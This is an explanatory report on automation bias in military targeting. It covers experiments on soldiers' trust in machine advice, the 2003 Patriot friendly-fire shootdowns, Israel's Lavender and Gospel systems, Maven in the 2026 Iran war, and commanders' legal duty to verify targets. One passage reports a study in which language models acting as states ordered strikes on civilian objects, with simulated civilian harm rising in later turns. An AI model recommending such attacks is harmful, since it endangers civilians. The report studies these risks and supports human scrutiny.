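Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example when an analyst approves an attack on a bus that software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when the analyst overlooks a missile launcher that the software didn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the evidence shows that the machine does better.

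Researchers cannot tell from an approval rate alone whether people accept wrong recommendations or reject good ones. An analyst who accepts 90 of 100 recommendations may have rejected the ten wrong ones, or ten good ones. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the right answer.

Heavy workloads, hard tasks and short deadlines encourage automation bias because checking takes time and effort. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people also made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system be right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next recommendation. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that people may defer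 to a machine so that they can share the blame with it if the decision turns out badly.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that algorithm aversion, or distrust of a machine's advice, often follows a visible mistake, even if the system is normally very reliable. High stakes and confidence in one's own ability also make people more reluctant to take a machine's advice. A crew that trusts a system too much could therefore come to trust it too little after its first obvious failure.

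### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The participants were 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. They learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five images with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

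After most of their answers, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Harder images raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and a description of extensive testing raised it by a little under 2. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified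 none.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct and a person who failed every practice image had good reason to listen to it. The figures therefore show what affects how open people are to machine advice, but they don't measure automation bias directly.

### West Point cadets and the same aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilians who were of similar age and had also attended university. This time they counted mistakes, using only the easier images, which showed enough for participants to find the right answer themselves.

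Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, don't overlap.

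Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is a sensible response to information about a system's quality. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians.

The experiment is good evidence that these cadets resisted bad advice better than these civilians did, but it can't show why. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores partly corrects for this gap, but not for the three years between the two surveys or any difference in how hard the two groups tried.

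Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. The cadets' figure is ten times their rate of automation bias, but comparing the two is misleading. The totals imply that the aversion count includes every trial in which the AI gave correct advice and the participant didn't switch, even if the participant was already right.

The published figure can be roughly corrected. The cadets received correct advice in about half of their 516 trials, or 258, and changed their answers in about 29 of those. If they were already right 77% of the time, as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 answers needed changing, and they would have refused about 30 useful corrections, or 6% of all their trials. That is still about half of the corrections they needed, so aversion was a real problem, but a smaller one than the published figure suggests.

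### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war against a peer adversary and to rate their trust in AI technologies whose features he varied at random. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.70 for technologies with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

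Lushenko measured attitudes, not behaviour, so these officers may defer to machines more than their answers seem to suggest. An officer can report distrust of a system in a survey and still accept its output late at night with 40 targets waiting. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) had already warned that officers may approve technologies they don't trust.

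### Newer experiments with soldiers

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study of decisions to strike, Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

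This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people who prefer human sources may still fail to catch a machine's errors. They could discount all of its recommendations a little and still approve most of the bad ones. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations. He also contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with software that could produce 50 in a day. A survey can't easily reproduce the fatigue of reviewing that many.

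In 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated gun, and had to decide whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips had labels that imitated those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

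This result could have occurred because the trainees could see the person for themselves, or because the researchers had told them that the labels might be wrong. The experiment was also too small to rule out important effects. In one set of clips, the estimate is compatible with correct labels having modestly lowered the odds of a right decision, tripled them, or had any effect in between.

Advice had much more influence in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked on command exercises with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human adviser. Each cadet then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The robot or human adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The rate was almost the same for the robot and the human, but the groups were so small that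 the true difference could be as much as 26 percentage points either way.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds, 28 changed again, and 16 ended up where they had started. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these changes don't count as automation bias. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so it can't rule out that some people would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the study suggests that the most recent recommendation can strongly influence a judgement about how much civilian harm to accept.

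People may rely on machines most when they can't check the answer themselves, which would help reconcile these results. The Australian trainees could see whether a man held a rifle or a camera, and they ignored the labels. The cadets facing a moral dilemma had no fact to check, and half of them followed the advice. An analyst who gets a name from software that has searched millions of phone records also can't see whether the answer is right. Wood and colleagues urge caution about generalizing across kinds of military AI, and that caution applies to these experiments too.

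### Language models as advisers

Unlike a label on a screen, a language model can give fluent arguments for a recommendation. *Robots in the moral loop* cites earlier research in which people trusted text-only systems enough to change their moral choices. Those studies weren't military, and the experiment with cadets used a short written recommendation rather than a conversation.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what language models might recommend in a crisis. The study had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as countries in 90 simulated crises, with no human participants. All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

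The change over time may matter more for human supervisors. In Drinkall's study, the average score for simulated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If a planning tool behaved like this, staff would learn to trust it from its early recommendations, just before it began making more harmful ones.

### Why most nominations can be wrong

The value of a human check depends partly on how rare lawful targets are. Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, 50 of which are lawful targets, and flags 90% of the targets and 5% of everything else. It would flag 45 lawful targets and about 47 other objects (5% of 950), so about 49% of the objects it flags would be lawful targets.

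The same software classifies about 95% of the 1,000 objects correctly, because it correctly ignores about 900 harmless ones. One of the officers Lushenko surveyed wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems, but precision is a different measure from accuracy: it is the share of nominations that are right. The software would meet a 95% accuracy standard, after rounding, with a precision of 49%.

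The table shows what different people would add by checking the nominations.

| What the person does | Lawful targets approved | Other objects approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every nomination | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Rejects half the errors and no lawful targets | 45 | 23.75 | 65% |
| Rejects half the errors and a fifth of the lawful targets | 36 | 23.75 | 60% |
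| Rejects half of all nominations at random | 22.5 | 23.75 | 49% |

A reviewer who approves every target the machine nominates catches none of its errors. General distrust is no better at separating targets from errors, because a reviewer who rejects half the nominations at random halves the number of wrongful attacks but also gives up half the lawful targets.

The 65% in the second row requires an independent check, one that can succeed where the software failed. The share of correct approvals would rise to about 79% if a second person with different evidence removed half of the remaining errors, but it might stay at 65% if that person looked only at the same blurred image. None of these checks would find the five targets that the software missed, because the staff see only what it flags.

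### When a confidence of 0.94 means 94%

Targeting software may display a confidence score with each nomination. If the software is calibrated, about 94 of every 100 nominations with a score of 0.94 are correct. Testers can check this by collecting, say, 500 past nominations with scores close to 0.94 and counting the correct ones. If the software is calibrated, they should find about 470. If they find 350, nominations with that score are correct only about 70% of the time.

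Many classifiers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that nobody has checked in this way. These numbers aren't probabilities, but they can still help rank objects, since an object scored 0.94 may be more likely to be a target than one scored 0.80.

Even a calibrated score can become wrong when the software moves. Suppose testers calibrated it on a range where half the objects were lawful targets, and the army then uses it where only 5% are. At a score of 0.94, the odds on the range were 0.94 to 0.06, or about 15.7 to 1. If targets and other objects look the same as before, the new odds are

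15.7 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.82 to 1,

which is a probability of about 45%. The screen still shows 0.94, and the software has not malfunctioned. Harmless objects are simply much more common, so more of them happen to look like targets.

A score, like an overall error rate, can be right on average but too high for buildings and too low for vehicles. It also covers only what an object is, not whether attacking it would be lawful.

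Calibration alone doesn't make software useful. If 5% of the objects in an area are targets, a program that gave every object a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the targets.

The aircraft experiments varied how researchers described an adviser's testing, not a numerical score, so they can't show how soldiers respond to a score such as 0.94 on a screen. Cadets in the experiments did take claims about an adviser's quality seriously, which makes a misleading score more dangerous.

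### Tests of remedies

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but nobody assigned cadets to AI training at random, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, background in AI didn't measurably predict who followed wrong advice. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction could increase reliance on AI before deeper knowledge reduces it. A better test would give half a class practice with software that has planted mistakes, then compare how both halves handle new mistakes.

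Practice at the task may help as much as lessons about AI. In the nine-country experiment, people who were good at identifying aircraft were less likely to switch their answers, whatever they knew about algorithms. An analyst who can recognize a launcher unaided can compare the software's answer with their own.

Explanations have more direct experimental support, though for a different purpose. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between approval of human and machine recommendations. Reducing this aversion helps if the recommendations are right, but a persuasive explanation could also get more wrong ones approved. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users think critically about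 the output and verify it independently. For example, a screen could give an analyst two dated photographs and a conflicting report to verify, instead of only the label "matches known pattern".

Warning people that the software makes mistakes takes less effort, but the Australian experiment can't show whether a warning works, because all the trainees received one and there was no comparison group.

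Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and wrong advice still changed some of their answers. Deciding first therefore doesn't eliminate automation bias, though it may reduce it. Measuring any reduction would require a second group that saw the advice before deciding.

This remedy is also harder to use with a list of nominations, because an object's presence on the list reveals the machine's answer. Staff could mix in objects that the software didn't flag. In the example of 1,000 objects, adding 92 randomly chosen unflagged objects to the 92 or so nominations would double the work. But analysts would have a real decision to make about each object, and the added objects would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five missed targets.

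Presenting opposing considerations together might also help. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends this for advice on moral questions, because so many cadets moved one way and then back when the recommendations came in sequence. The study didn't test showing cadets both at once.

Forced delay, in which the software makes a person wait before approving, has the least support from these experiments. The aircraft experiments limited people's time but didn't test a forced wait. A one-minute wait for each of 92 nominations would add about an hour and a half. That could be worthwhile if analysts used the minute to consult a second sensor, but there is little reason to expect much benefit if they spend it looking at the same picture.

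## What has happened when forces relied on machine recommendations

Researchers running an experiment know which advice was wrong, but investigators of a real attack have to work that out from logs, wreckage and memories. Armed forces keep most of the results secret. They have published the most about the US Army's Patriot missiles, which destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Public knowledge of Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes largely from unnamed officers. Most of the published numbers on American software in the 2026 war with Iran are about its speed.

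### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its computer identifies and ranks threats, and an operator has to authorize each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the experience left the Army very confident in it. By 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

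Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they got no reply to a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

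The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But it also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry reached the same conclusion.

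The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, and firing doctrine and training were only one of them. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on those found worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met these criteria. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture. Planners had also routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots were.

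After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They had units keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. In Hawley's reconstruction, radar interference early in April made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

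Only the Tornado shootdown fits the term "automation bias" well, though people often apply it to both. The crew that shot it down accepted a wrong classification and chose to fire. In the second case, the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do, so nobody knowingly approved a launch. The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the computers were in.

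Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, help explain why the errors were hard to avoid. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles they faced, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in every 20,000 flights. But they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units counted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). With so few real missiles in the sky, crews needed to be much more suspicious of alarms than the Army had taught them to be.

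The missing transponder reply was also weaker evidence than the crew had reason to think. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly and that training exercises had repeatedly shown this before.

The dispute is mostly about who was responsible. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the second missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do. He also found that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that the Army hadn't incorporated the warning into training or procedures. Hawley has a stake in this account, since he had cautioned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns vindicated him. But the Army's own findings support much of it. Its board criticized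 training that relied on rote drills, and according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, looks for the cause at an earlier stage, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically hear from soldiers only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. Hawley told its author about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because the money had already been spent.

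These explanations are compatible, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified. Still, investigators from two governments have linked the losses to what crews learned, and their findings are better evidence about doctrine than exists for any newer system.

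After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks waiting for permission would often have been too slow against ballistic missiles, but no more of them came. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

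### Aegis and a different relation between crew and machine

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships with much the same technology as Patriot. Both can identify threats and leave the launch to a person, or fire by themselves unless somebody intervenes. The Navy's doctrine and training give Aegis crews more to do than Patriot crews have. According to CSET, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also taught crews to expect failures. In a 1991 training manual, it warned that an aircraft might not answer because the identification equipment was faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate.

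A Patriot crew with that training might have treated the Tornado's silence as a reason to look for more evidence. But the Navy's manual also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Sailors who followed it might also have fired with one minute to decide, so the Navy's approach helps most when there is time to look for more evidence.

Crews can also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship. Greater trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner. *Machine Failing* argues that the crew were not solely to blame, because the way the Navy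 developed the system set its users up to fail.

CSET concludes that two organizations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine and training, and that both can still have mishaps. The comparison doesn't show which approach causes fewer deaths, because ships have larger crews than Patriot batteries and operate in different surroundings, and there are no public error rates for the two systems under similar conditions.

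### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Much less official material exists on the Israeli systems. The most detailed account of the Lavender software is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

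By their account, the military approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, officers did not have to examine the evidence behind each name. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Other software reported when a target had entered his family home, where the air force often attacked. Officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

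One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or has a militant's old phone.

The 10% figure is uncertain. If staff had checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people on the full list. Officers also told Abraham that the score needed to put someone on the list kept changing. A sample checked before the military lowered that score wouldn't represent the people added afterward.

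Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new system had produced 100 in a day and the military had attacked half of them. These figures show the change in scale but not how many of the targets were valid. Unnamed officers gave an error rate for Lavender, but no one has given one for Gospel.

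The Israeli military rejected this description of Lavender. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that scores people by their links to known militants could fit both descriptions. An army's directive can also require independent examination while its officers, with hundreds of names waiting, check each one much more quickly. The important disagreement is whether commanders permitted this. If they did, their permission had replaced the written procedure; otherwise, officers broke the rules and supervisors failed to notice. The directives, sample results and approval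 logs could settle this, but they are secret.

Later reporting has supported +972's account of how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its attacks complied with the law. The Times report doesn't confirm Lavender's error rate or show how common 20-second reviews were, and outside lawyers assessing the programme have to start from the same disputed facts.

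Much of the harm in these accounts did not result from machine error. If Lavender correctly identified a junior militant and an officer approved an attack on his home that killed 20 relatives, more accurate software would not have prevented those deaths. People chose the limit on civilian deaths and the time and place of the attack. When a civilian was wrongly marked as a militant, however, the software or its data failed, and the check that followed was too brief to catch the error.

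### Maven before the war with Iran

The American Maven Smart System covers more of the targeting cycle than Lavender. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in video or satellite pictures. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels.

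Maven could improve those checks. Its founding director, Drew Cukor, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to process more targets. CSIS believes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing and includes no error rates from combat.

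An attack can be wrong even when the software's detection is correct, as in one early strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home.

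If that account is accurate, the image recognition correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was concluding that the people inside were a threat. A commander in the middle of a raid may have had little time to check, and a doctrine that treats detection as only the first step can't provide more time. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so the public doesn't know what evidence the commander had besides the detection.

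Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. According to the headline, harm increased. That contradicts any simple claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and harm could also have risen because the military carried out more strikes or changed the rules for approving them.

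### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on its Maven software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced after a contract dispute. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the targeting system, since it was one component of Maven. Nobody has published which recommendations Claude influenced.

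American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 in less than a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS figures, reports that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month for the joint American and Israeli campaign, which averages about 430 a day.

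It is much harder to say how much of this pace came from Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. Both comparisons can be right only if they measure different things, such as the number of targets a staff can process and the number the whole force can strike. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and the enemy's defences. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the scale and pace of the operations seemed new, but armed forces had been adding AI to targeting for years.

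A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff may have spent longer on each, because many teams can work at once and they had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. Some targets on a prepared list may have changed since staff last examined them. Staff would have had less time to check targets found later in the campaign. Cooper promised that people would always make the final decisions, but he didn't say how long they had. He also said that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

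The Pentagon has published little about what happened when its forces relied on machine recommendations. It declined to give Breaking Defense (2026) specific examples of what its AI tools had produced in the conflict. The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor reported on its role.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is weak reassurance, because Patriot's computer also worked as programmed when the Tornado's descent matched its criteria. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that the systems are meant to generate as many high-value targets as possible and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, even perfectly accurate recommendations could have served a poor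 strategy.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Defense One puts the death toll at 175, and Klare at more than 170, most of them students. Klare also cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. The military had not officially accepted responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* described later changes to the military's procedures.

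The strike quickly became part of the argument about military AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw it as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the developer wasn't involved and can't establish what happened. The command used Maven that day, but that doesn't show that Maven recommended the school. None of these accounts establishes that an AI error caused the strike.

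Several kinds of failure could send a missile to a school, and investigators would need different records to identify each one.

| Possible failure | How it could happen | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Software labels a school as a military building | The nomination, its confidence score and the images behind it |
| Old data | A database lists a military use that has ended | The date and source of the last update |
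| Procedure | Staff skip a required check, or the procedure doesn't require a recent one | The approval log and the instructions in force |
| Judgement | Staff see signs of a school but misread or discount them | What the screen displayed and the reasons staff gave |

More than one of these could apply. Suppose a database still listed a school as a barracks. Software that retrieved the entry correctly would still have repeated an old human error. A recent photograph might have revealed the mistake, but only if the procedure required somebody to look at one and that person recognized a playground. Retraining the software would help if it had mislabeled the building, but it would not correct the outdated entry.

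The Pentagon's revised targeting manual reportedly allows more use of AI, but it can't explain the strike on the school because it came out in April 2026, after staff had prepared the first strikes. They worked under the 2018 edition, which already required them to validate a target and estimate collateral damage. The public record doesn't show whether they followed those steps or, if they did, whether their information was out of date.

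Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Software could do this well if it compared every target on a list with recent pictures, which a human staff might never have time to do. But if the program checking a target drew on the same outdated database as the program that recommended it, their results would match, and an officer might mistake that for confirmation.

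## What a commander must do before acting on a recommendation

An officer who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether the recommendation came from an analyst or a program. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, and a court would compare the decision with that of a reasonable commander. Superiors may also be liable if they fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes. Diplomats negotiated the relevant treaty, Additional Protocol I, in the 1970s, long before officers received machine recommendations with confidence scores.

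An article on The Cove, the Australian Army site, describes a test case in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation at 0247 from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", then asks the partner's staff an improvised question and authorizes the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

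According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this situation, and the commander was lucky to improvise the right process. Additional Protocol I and Australian rules of engagement still bind the commander, whoever built the model, but Australia has no published procedure for applying them in ninety seconds. The clean strike is weak evidence that the process was right, because a commander who approved every recommendation unread would usually get the same result if most of the model's recommendations are correct.

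### What a reasonable commander would have believed

A much-used wording of the test comes from the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges assessed whether an attack was disproportionate by asking what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. They applied a similar test to distinction, under which attackers may target a person only if they reasonably believe, on that information, that the person is a combatant, and must treat the person as a civilian if in doubt.

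The proportionality test depends on what the attacker expected, not on what happened. In one shelling incident, judges treated the attack as disproportionate because of the civilian harm it was clearly likely to cause, even though half of the victims were soldiers. A commander who reasonably believes a false report may have committed no crime, even if the resulting strike kills a family.

The treaty doesn't set a minimum probability, so a commander who sees a score of 0.94 has to judge how much weight to give it. The true chance that the recommendation is right may be much lower than 0.94, especially where lawful targets are rare. The commander can reasonably give the score a lot of weight if testers are known to have checked the scores in this theatre and on this kind of target, but has much less to rely on when all that is known is that the number is high.

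The tribunal held that recklessness, but not negligence, is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who forgets to ask how old the data are is probably negligent. An officer who knows that the model often mistakes homes for command posts, and approves a strike on a home without other evidence, could well be reckless. Negligence can still breach the duty to verify and lead to discipline.

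A commander may also lack information that someone else in the force has. Suppose a weapon reviewer found that the model does badly on buildings, but the warning never reached the unit. The commander may then have acted reasonably, and the main failure would lie with whoever didn't pass it on.

Nasu (2025) distinguishes between how commanders apply the law during operations, through training and supervision, and how outside reviewers apply it afterwards. The commander at 0247 needs a method that works in ninety seconds, while a court could spend weeks on the same decision. A record of what the screen showed and what the commander asked would help the court avoid judging with hindsight.

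### Everything feasible to verify the target

Under Article 57 of the protocol, anyone who plans or approves an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. This duty is probably also customary law, which would bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) examines what the duty requires when software recommends targets, and concludes that a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets.

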